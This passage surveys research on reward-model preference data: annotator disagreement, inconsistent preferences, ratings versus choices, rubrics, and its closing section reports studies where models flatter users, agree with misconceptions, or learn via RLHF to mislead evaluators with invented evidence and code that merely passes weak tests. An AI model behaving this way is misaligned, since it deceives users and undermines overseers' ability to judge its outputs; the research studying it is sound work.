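Other developers remove contested pairs. The original public release of HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset, left out pairs with high disagreement. Filtering treats a split vote as a sign of a bad item or careless labeling, and it distorts the remaining data. Suppose four annotators judge each pair, 70 per cent of people would choose y₁, and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs. About a quarter of such pairs survive, and 97 per cent of the survivors favor y₁. Filtering alone raises the fitted score gap from 0.85 to 3.39, four times its original size.

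A *soft label* is the share of votes that each response received. Training on a soft label of 0.7 gives the same loss as averaging over 70 separate votes for one response and 30 for the other. Soft labels and separate votes therefore produce the same Bradley–Terry scores when every pair has the same number of votes. Both methods assume that each vote deserves equal weight and that the annotators represent the people the developer cares about. The shares are also imprecise when there are few annotators. If 70 per cent of people favor y₁, four randomly chosen annotators will split evenly or favor y₂ about 35 per cent of the time.

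Keeping every label with the annotator's identity preserves the most information. Researchers can later use it to look for lasting differences between annotators or to model them individually. Both uses depend on an annotator's labels having something stable in common.

### Perspectivism and its critics

Since about 2021, a growing number of researchers have objected to treating disagreement as noise. *Perspectivism* keeps differing annotations as valid viewpoints instead of merging them into one correct label. Xu and Jurgens credit Cabitza, Campagner and Basile with formalizing it in 2023. Khurana and colleagues describe a weak form, in which researchers consider several perspectives only while collecting annotations. In the strong form, the model's output must also reflect them. Barbara Plank proposed the term *human label variation* in 2022 because "disagreement" can suggest that at least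 one person is wrong.

A Bradley–Terry model trained on every annotator's vote is perspectivist only in the weak sense, because its training data includes different viewpoints but it gives each response a single score. The strong form would require something like a distribution of scores or a score that depends on who is asking.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that researchers often confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but this doesn't make the annotator prejudiced. For example, nine annotators might call a post hateful because it contains a slur, while the tenth belongs to the group that has reclaimed the word and knows that the writer belongs to it too. The tenth label is the outlier, but it may be the best informed.

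That argument is about expertise, and it fits the quality reading quite well, since it implies that the other nine annotators misjudged the post. Fleisig and colleagues also make a more distinctively perspectivist argument, that some questions have no single correct answer, either because the task is underspecified or because reasonable people who fully understand it still differ. A majority label for such a question would show which group of annotators was larger, and that depends on whom the developer hired.

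Perspectivism can preserve mistakes. An annotator who picks "Jacob Zuma" as South Africa's current president because their knowledge is out of date is making a factual error, not offering a perspective. Labels from people who clicked without reading are even less valuable. Fleisig and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem, and expect perspectivist methods to see limited use until researchers find ways to maintain data quality without discarding disagreement.

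Fleisig and colleagues suggest several ways to remove careless annotators without removing those who hold unpopular views. Researchers can include control items so clear that no attentive person could reasonably disagree, and remove annotators who fail them. They can also check whether annotators agree with their own earlier labels, look at how long annotators take, or require several rounds of qualification tasks. Finally, they can set explicit limits on which differences count as valid. In their example, a painting of a bird could reasonably be labeled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat".

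The quality checks can catch carelessness but not sincere false beliefs. Someone who firmly believes that Zuma is president will give the same answer every time and may pass all the control items. Only the explicit limits would exclude that vote, and a developer has to decide which questions have correct answers in order to set them. A perspectivist who wants to exclude factual mistakes therefore has to rely on an external standard for part of the data, even if the rest records only preferences.

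Disagreement between annotators doesn't always mean that their values conflict. Fleisig and colleagues imagine one annotator who prefers a response because it avoids discrimination and another who prefers its rival because it is concise. A third response with both qualities would satisfy them both. A score fitted to their votes on the original pair can't show that such a compromise exists.

### Contested pairs in two datasets

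Zhang and colleagues examined real disagreements by obtaining the individual votes behind two datasets previously available only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and its annotators could call a response slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators, who rated each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

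"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" calls a pair *diverging* if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all the votes were ties or slight preferences. About 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 74 of the 178 diverging pairs in the MultiPref test set, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, so many of these disagreements weren't just indecision between nearly equal responses.

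To find the causes of disagreement, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages in each column add up to about 160.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
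| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or otherwise faulty output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors. The prominence of style supports this, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask annotators why they voted as they did. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so a reader looking for a cause of disagreement will often find length. The "errors" class also covers faults in the responses, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently, so its share isn't the rate at which annotators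 made mistakes. No category covers annotators who had no real preference. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of just under 0.6).

The study also tested whether Bradley–Terry models can detect contested pairs. In principle, they have little ability to do so, because the best prediction is 50 per cent both when annotators are evenly split between strong opposing preferences and when they all consider the responses equal.

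In practice, the models predicted a winner in contested pairs with almost the same confidence as in pairs with an agreed winner. On MultiPref's diverging pairs, the average probability for the favored response was 80 per cent after training on majority labels and 66 per cent after training on every vote. Both figures were well above those for ties, so the models did distinguish contested pairs from ties to some extent.

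Zhang and colleagues then measured how well small score differences distinguished pairs that annotators strongly disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen agreed pair, and would be 0.5 by chance.

| Reward model | Accuracy on annotators' choices (MultiPref) | AUROC (MultiPref) | AUROC (HelpSteer2) |
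|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread for each response | 66.4% | 0.615 | 0.582 |

The Bradley–Terry models were slightly worse than chance at detecting disagreement. One possible reason is that features such as length divide annotators but also help predict the average vote, so the model becomes confident on pairs where tastes differ. The model in the last row is related to distributional preference learning and also learns from ties and the strength of each preference. It detected disagreement somewhat better without losing accuracy, though its score of 0.615 is still far from reliable.

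### Answers with no preference behind them

Perspectivists and defenders of the majority label both tend to assume that annotators have views to report. Ghafouri and colleagues question this, drawing on survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several political issues, people's answers correlated only weakly with their own answers at a later time. Many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion. When people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, their answers are called *non-attitudes*.

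A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90 per cent survival rate than when told of a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. Such a preference may be sincere at the time but not carry over to another occasion. Ghafouri and colleagues also recognize *measurement artifacts*, which result from confusion or inattention, and genuine preferences, which may still be only partly formed.

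Four proposed checks can help show whether annotators' judgments reflect genuine preferences. Researchers can ask an annotator to judge the same item again later, and a changed answer suggests a non-attitude. They can also reword an item without changing its meaning, and if the answer changes with the wording, that suggests a constructed preference. Reversing the order of two responses can expose annotators who aren't evaluating them carefully. Finally, researchers can check whether an annotator takes a coherent position across several items that involve the same value.

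In PRISM, where people score responses on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical responses from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

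These cases show that large reversals happen, but they are weak evidence of how common each type is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a stable preference about the content. They could imagine none about a greeting, so they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar exchange as a non-attitude. Estimates of the overall rate vary widely. In the main analysis of PRISM, 20 per cent of 683 similar pairs had gaps of at least 15 points, compared with about 55 per cent in a wider pool at the same similarity threshold.

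In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged equivalent in meaning. The same annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, the same researcher judged one prompt clearly worse, but annotators rated it at least 15 points less harmful than the other in 8 per cent of cases.

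### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms annotator:

inconsistency = (variance of the annotator's ratings within a harm theme) / (expected variance in a random set of the same annotator's ratings)

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts, on themes including self-harm and privacy, an average of 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. This figure is the gap between the two halves, although the paper's summary describes it as a shift produced by filtering. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

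The reversed majority verdicts on 18.6 per cent of prompts come from simulations with panels of five annotators. The appendix lists 17 reversals when only the more consistent annotators vote and 11 when only the less consistent ones do, but doesn't explain how these counts produce the 18.6 per cent figure. The results suggest that the choice of annotators matters for borderline prompts, but they don't show that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

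The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Suppose one annotator gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 10. Another gives 90 to the dangerous half of the prompts in each theme and 10 to the harmless half, and would give the same scores next week. The first annotator has a ratio of 0 and the second a ratio of about 1. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the second ratio as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but that annotator has judged the prompts one by one instead of by theme.

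### Does inconsistency show that no preference exists?

Repeating questions is a more direct test, but it also can't establish that an annotator has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that annotators who repeat a two-way choice only about half the time are probably producing non-attitudes. But someone with a real but weak preference, who picks y₁ 70 per cent of the time, will give the same answer twice only 58 per cent of the time. With 20 repeated items, the top of the range they recommend as a minimum, the standard error of that rate is about 11 percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish this person from someone who chooses at random.

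Defenders of random utility models can say that the theory already allows for inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but not for non-attitudes or for answers that depend on irrelevant features such as wording. Adding a noise parameter for each annotator or item wouldn't remove the need to separate these cases, because a developer should discard a non-attitude but respond to a constructed preference by improving the question.

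The reply is strongest where the irrelevant influence pushes choices in one direction. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a settled view prefer the shorter of two responses. If a fifth of all labels come from people with no view who choose at random, the shorter response is still chosen 58 per cent of the time, and the score gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.32. But if those people always choose the longer response because it looks more thorough, the shorter one is chosen only 48 per cent of the time, and the longer one gets the higher score.

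A random utility model gives two equally good responses the same score, which is correct if the annotator has considered both and would be happy with either. But an annotator with no view about the responses (a "non-attitude") can also choose each one half the time. One way to distinguish the two cases would be to improve one response slightly, for example by correcting a small mistake, and ask again. An indifferent annotator who notices the correction should now usually choose the improved response, whereas someone with no view has no reason to change how they choose.

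## Absolute ratings compared with pairwise choices

If one annotator finds two responses equally excellent and another finds them equally useless, both may pick each response half the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first would rate both responses 7 and the second would rate both 1. Ratings therefore carry information that choices lack. Whether ratings measure quality while choices measure preference still needs testing, because the two formats may record the same judgment in different detail.

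### What each format records

Choices alone can't show that both responses in a pair are bad. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this by letting annotators say that neither response was valid, an option the later HelpSteer3 guidelines also include. But Wang and colleagues excluded those judgments from the data, so the reward model didn't learn from them.

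Wang and colleagues also had ratings for the same responses, so they could compare the scores each format produces. A reward model trained on helpfulness ratings typically gives scores from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). Their best Bradley–Terry model, whose scores have no fixed zero, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on a set of test responses. A developer could use the ratings model to discard every response below 3, but could use the Bradley–Terry model only to discard the worst of several responses to the same prompt.

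Ratings depend on how each person uses the scale. An annotator who always rates responses two points lower than another may still make the same choices. Ratings are also coarse. On a whole-number scale, someone who thinks two responses deserve 4.4 and 3.6 has to rate both as 4, but would choose the first if asked to compare them.

### Asking the same question in both formats

Either format can ask about liking or about a stated standard:

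| | Rating | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | How much do you enjoy this coffee? | Which coffee do you prefer? |
| A stated standard | How well does this message fit the reader's opinion? | Which message fits the reader's opinion better? |

Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, used both absolute ratings and pairwise choices. Language models answered people's concerns about vaccines and tried to connect each answer to an opinion the reader held, such as strong support for the military. A well-tailored answer had to meet written criteria, including answering the concern fully, accepting the opinion as true and linking the two in a meaningful way. Some annotators rated single answers from 1 to 5, and others chose the better-tailored of two. Both groups were judging how well the answers were tailored, rather than reporting which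 ones they liked.

Annotators agreed with one another on 57.3 per cent of comparisons when they chose directly, and on 44.2 per cent when their ratings were compared. Stureborg and colleagues attribute part of the gap to ties, which made up 8.5 per cent of pairs with direct choices and 19.5 per cent with ratings. They had also found it hard to decide when "well tailored" becomes "very well tailored". In this case, annotators applied a stated standard more reliably by choosing than by rating.

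### When ratings and choices disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, reported an early case of disagreement between the two formats. They had 13 annotators rate single responses from 1 to 7, and 13 others choose between the two responses in a pair or call them equal, using 500 pairs from a small language model. They advised both groups to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own subjective judgment. They then combined three people's answers in each format and checked whether the ratings implied the same verdict as the choices.

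The verdicts differed for 59.4 per cent of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58 per cent for people, but its tables show that this is the figure for GPT-3.5, which judged 42,000 pairs in both formats.) Most of the inconsistency involved ties:

| Verdicts from ratings and choices | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both favor the same response | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both are ties | 13.3% | 27.7% |
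| Only one is a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| They favor opposite responses | 14.2% | 8.9% |

So about three-quarters of the human inconsistency came from pairs that were tied in only one format. A coarse scale could produce many of these ties even if both groups judged the responses the same way.

The rest may partly reflect ordinary disagreement between people, since different people did the rating and the choosing. Bansal and colleagues also found that one annotator's choice matched the combined choice of three others 62.7 per cent of the time, counting half a match when only one side was a tie. By the same rule, the ratings matched the choices 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1 per cent of the time. Changing the format therefore reduced agreement about as much as changing the annotator did. This comparison slightly understates the effect of format, because the ratings and the choices each combined three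 people's answers, which should have removed some noise and raised agreement.

The GPT-3.5 results are better evidence that format matters. Excluding ties in either format, the model rated one response higher but chose the other in the pairwise comparison 38 per cent of the time. Differences between people can't explain this, because a single model made all the judgments at temperature zero.

In a smaller follow-up, annotators explained their answers, and their explanations don't support a simple division between quality and preference. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words. Raters penalized one response heavily for breaking the rules, but two of the three people who compared the responses chose it, one of them because it turned the task into a riddle and the other response was boring. Here the ratings look more like judgments of quality. In another task, however,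 two of the three people comparing responses chose the one they thought followed the instructions better, while raters rated the other slightly higher. In that case, the people comparing responses seem to have applied the rules more strictly than the raters did.

### Preference reversals

Psychologists had found a more systematic conflict between formats decades earlier. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between gambles and to put a price on each one. Suppose one gamble gives a 90 per cent chance of winning $10 and another a 10 per cent chance of winning $90. Many people choose a gamble like the first but put a higher price on one like the second.

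Lichtenstein and Slovic found that when people's choices and prices conflicted, people had usually chosen the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. If people valued the two gambles equally, random errors would produce conflicts in both directions about equally often. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that someone setting a price starts from the amount to be won and doesn't adjust enough for the odds. Changing the format therefore changed how much weight people gave to the prize.

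Something similar could happen with responses. An annotator can check whether a single response follows the instructions, so instruction-following may dominate ratings. A difference in length is easier to notice when two responses appear side by side, so length may count for more in choices. But the disagreements that Bansal and colleagues found don't establish such an effect, because each human annotator worked in only one format and the researchers didn't predict which feature would gain weight.

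A true preference reversal would be a problem for the view that the score measures preference, because neither the rating nor the choice is obviously the person's real preference. Assuming that the rating measures quality would not resolve the conflict either, because in the gambling experiments Lichtenstein and Slovic suspected that the absolute judgment (the price) was distorted.

### Ratings and choices from the same annotators

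For each prompt, the annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* rated two responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie.

The two formats agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the gap in helpfulness ratings. When the two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases, which suggests that the choices recorded differences too small for the five-point scale. The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who have just rated one response higher may feel obliged to choose it, and because Wang and colleagues had dropped outlying annotations before calculating the correlation.

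They then trained reward models on each kind of label, using the same prompts and responses. RewardBench is a set of 2,985 tasks that checks whether a reward model gives a designated better response the higher score:

| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, loss weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
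| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

A further adjustment to the last model raised its score to 94.1. Ratings and choices were about equally useful once the training took preference strength into account, and combining them helped a little. If they measured very different things, we might expect one kind of model to do much better than the other on a test with fixed answers.

The weighted loss multiplies the usual loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", which partly restores the intensity that ordinary choices leave out. Suppose that, across many similar pairs, annotators rate the short response slightly better 70 times and the long one much better 30 times. Ordinary training puts the short response ahead by ln(70/30), or 0.85. With the weights, the totals are 70 × 1 = 70 and 30 × 3 = 90, so the long response leads by ln(90/70), or 0.25.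 The developer chooses the weights, and nothing in the annotators' answers shows that a strong preference should count exactly three times as much as a slight one.

### Weights as preferences

When annotators rate several attributes separately, someone still has to decide how to combine the ratings, so the overall score is less objective than it can look. Suppose annotators agree that response A deserves 4 for correctness and 2 for coherence, and that response B deserves 3 and 4. If correctness has a weight of 0.7 and coherence 0.3, A scores 3.4 and B scores 3.3. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A scores 3.2 and B scores 3.4. A scores higher only if correctness has more than two-thirds of the total weight.

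People who agree about every attribute of two responses can still disagree about which is better, because they differ on how much each attribute matters. A developer who sets the weights for the attributes puts their own priorities into the score. Asking annotators for one overall rating of helpfulness avoids explicit weights, but each annotator then has to weigh the attributes privately. Bradley faced the same problem with official food grades.

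A *rubric* is a more detailed version of this method. It lists specific things that a response should or shouldn't contain and assigns points to each. Its author chooses the items and their points, and the written list lets others see and challenge those choices. If a user's goal or a company policy determines the points, the total can estimate quality by that standard. Otherwise, it partly measures the author's preferences.

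### Attorneys with and without a rubric

JudgmentBench, in which Yang and colleagues had attorneys compare legal work of deliberately varied quality, is also the most direct test of rubrics against comparisons. The 51 attorneys had a median of ten years' experience, and the 30 tasks included revising an indemnification clause to favor a client. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the responses, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance. For any given task, each attorney either scored three responses, one at each level, using a rubric written by legal experts, or compared the same three in pairs, with no ties allowed.

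| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks with excellent ranked above intermediate, after pooling | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

(For rubrics, the second row compares two scores from the same attorney and counts a tie as half.)

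The gap in rank correlation is much larger than the gap between single judgments because pooling magnifies a moderate difference in accuracy. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels within a task. The majority of 17 independent judgments is right about 93 per cent of the time if each judgment has an accuracy of 66.9 per cent, but only about 64 per cent of the time if each has an accuracy of 54.2 per cent.

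The rubrics did poorly partly because they often failed to separate the responses. When Yang and colleagues compared responses from different quality levels on a single criterion that awarded points, both received the same score about three-quarters of the time. The criteria were largely relevant, since 67 of the 84 items in five sampled rubrics concerned the six dimensions, mostly completeness. Other rubrics might have done better.

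### Did the attorneys recognize quality or length?

The longer response was also the one intended to be better in 99.3 per cent of the pairs, so an attorney who always picked the longer one would have matched the intended order almost every time. The attorneys matched it only 66.9 per cent of the time, so they didn't choose by length alone, but length could still have helped them.

To test this, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 attorneys for 300 comparisons that they had made before. The excellent response stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than it. The excellent response had won 70.3 per cent of these comparisons the first time, and it now won 43.7 per cent. If being longer helps the excellent response exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, then

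0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

where L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else. Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. About two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was therefore associated with length. Without a difference in length, the excellent response would win about 57 per cent of the time.

This estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 6 to 57 per cent for the share of the advantage not associated with length. The effect of length is also not necessarily a bias, because a longer memo may contain more useful analysis, and the rewritten responses may have improved in other ways. But the result makes the study weaker evidence that choices track quality than its main figures suggest.

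Attorneys with at least 20 years' experience matched the intended order in only 55.7 per cent of comparisons, while those with three years or less matched it in 74.6 per cent. This adds to the doubt about the intended order, because if it were a good measure of legal quality, we would expect more experienced attorneys to match it more often. The groups were small, so the difference may be partly chance, but it could also mean that thoroughness matters less to senior attorneys than it did in the prompts.

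Yang and colleagues regard absolute ratings and pairwise choices as two different definitions of quality. Their constructed levels add a third, in which each of the six dimensions makes a response better. A partner who wants a one-page answer may reject that third definition.

### Language models as judges and rubrics as rewards

Developers increasingly use language models to apply both formats. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested recovered the intended order better by comparing responses than by scoring them with the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered it in 89.0 per cent of comparisons but in only 46.5 per cent of cases with the rubrics. Its comparisons matched the intended order far more often than the attorneys' did, but this doesn't show that Claude is a better judge of legal work than they are, because always picking the longer response would have done even better.

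Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that irrelevant features swayed language-model judges more easily in comparisons than in separate ratings. The JudgmentBench figures might suggest the opposite, but the results are compatible. Responding to an attractive surface feature makes comparisons look accurate when the better response has that feature and inaccurate when the worse one does.

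The rubric scores from another judge, GPT-5.4, show how much can depend on weights. These are its average points for responses at each level:

| Intended quality | Points awarded | Points deducted | Total | Total if deductions count half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 8.45 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 8.75 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 8.80 |

With full deductions, the excellent responses come last. If the deductions count half, the order matches the intended one, although GPT-5.4 has not changed its mind about a single criterion. A client who fears errors might reasonably prefer the full deductions. (Among the attorneys, removing the deductions made little difference.)

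These weights matter more when developers use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Gunjal and colleagues in which models trained with rubric rewards did better in medicine and science than models trained with rewards from direct ratings. They also cite a 2025 result by Viswanathan and colleagues that favored checklists over reward models trained on preferences for following instructions. These results suggest that rubrics can be useful rewards where experts can say in advance what a good answer needs. Much of this work assumes that rubrics based on a reference answer are about as informative as rubrics written by experts, but that is doubtful in fields where experts dispute the reference answer.

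Rubrics can also come from choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses preference data to train a model that writes rubrics. If the annotators favored long reports, such a model may learn to write criteria that reward length. The reward would then look like an absolute measure of quality but would still reflect the annotators' preferences.

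### Whether format settles what the score measures

Whether people rate responses or choose between them can affect which language model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 responses to a prompt. People then judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When people chose between responses, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated responses, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

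The training loss doesn't seem to be the cause. In a further test with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the researchers converted the ratings into choices and trained both reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss. Each model still did better under the format its labels came from, so the labels themselves reflected the format to some extent.

That trace doesn't correspond to the difference between quality and preference, because GPT-3.5 had the same guidelines for both formats. Seeing two responses together doesn't automatically turn a judgment of quality into a preference either. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings for two responses shown side by side, and these conflicted with the separate ratings in 58 per cent of pairs. Annotators gave ratings in both cases, so whether they see the responses together or separately may matter as much as whether they rate them or choose between them.

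Format alone therefore doesn't determine what a score measures. A developer could separate the effect of format from the effect of the question by randomly assigning annotators to four groups. Two groups would report how much they like the responses, one by rating them and the other by choosing between them. The other two would judge how well the responses follow a written policy, one in each format. If format determined what the score measures, the two rating groups would rank the responses alike despite answering different questions. If the rankings depended on the question instead, a reward model trained on ratings of liking would still learn preferences, and one trained on choices under the policy would learn to estimate compliance.

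## When the preferred response is not the better one

Suppose an annotator prefers a long answer about a medicine to a short one, and a pharmacist finds that the long answer gives the wrong dose. The annotator may have overlooked the error. They may have accurately reported that they liked the long answer more. Or they may have valued something the pharmacist didn't check, such as a clear list of side effects.

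Telling the annotator about the dose and asking again would help separate these explanations. An annotator who misjudged the answer should change their choice, while one who was saying which answer they liked may not. Without that follow-up, the best clues are what the researchers asked people to judge and whether anything other than a mistake could explain the result.

### Agreement with a mistaken user

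*Sycophancy* is the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied its causes in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare about 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, then predicted the annotators' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

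"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared responses that agreed convincingly with responses that corrected the user. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of a preference for falsehood, because the bare correction explained nothing and a reader could reasonably value an explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

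Five crowdworkers without internet access also judged each pair of responses, one agreeing with a user's misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing responses didn't flatter them. When they chose one, most likely a persuasive argument had misled them or they already shared the misconception.

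Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce sycophancy by combining the preferences of more people. By the logic of the jury theorem, this helps only when a misconception fools a minority of annotators. If an invented statistic convinces most of them, their errors have a common cause and don't cancel out, so extra votes make the wrong verdict more likely.

### Approval without correctness

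*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback could make wrong answers more convincing. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The question-answering task used two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments. In the programming task, programs earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests, which were meant to imitate how the students checked programs.

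| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed. The trained question-answering models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

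Wen and colleagues asked these evaluators whether each output was correct and paid them more for being right ($3 instead of $1.50 on the question task). When the evaluators approved wrong answers, they were therefore misjudging correctness rather than reporting what they liked.

This may not reveal much about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the language model had received only the beginning of each story during training. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, GPT-4o judged the shortened story insufficient to determine the answer. The reward models never received the story at all. A language model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

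Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but this time they supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. The language model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

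The replication did not include the human evaluation, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. The original result therefore still shows that people with the passage in front of them can become worse at spotting wrong answers as the arguments improve, but it no longer shows that standard training on annotators' preferences tends to cause this. The 72 per cent result is even some evidence that the score measures quality, since a reward model trained on general preferences led the language model toward correct answers once both had the relevant text.

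### Flattering advice

Wen and colleagues had answer keys, but no answer key exists for advice about a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used verdicts from a Reddit forum where people post to ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose four cases in which the community had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the community.

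In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Across the three experiments, participants rated the quality of the flattering replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher. Flattery also made them 25 to 62 per cent more convinced that they were in the right, and 10 to 28 per cent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

The researchers asked about the quality of the reply, so the wording of the question didn't invite people to report only how much they liked it. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the research, participants also called the flattering chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants described the critical one that way. This suggests that many sincerely mistook support for impartial advice. Some may have valued comfort, which the Reddit verdict doesn't cover.

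The verdict is also a weaker standard than an answer key, because it records what other people thought. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict may reflect the norms of a particular community, though they report similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgments as the baseline. The live experiment had no verdict. The researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and they would have been right to give its advice a low rating.

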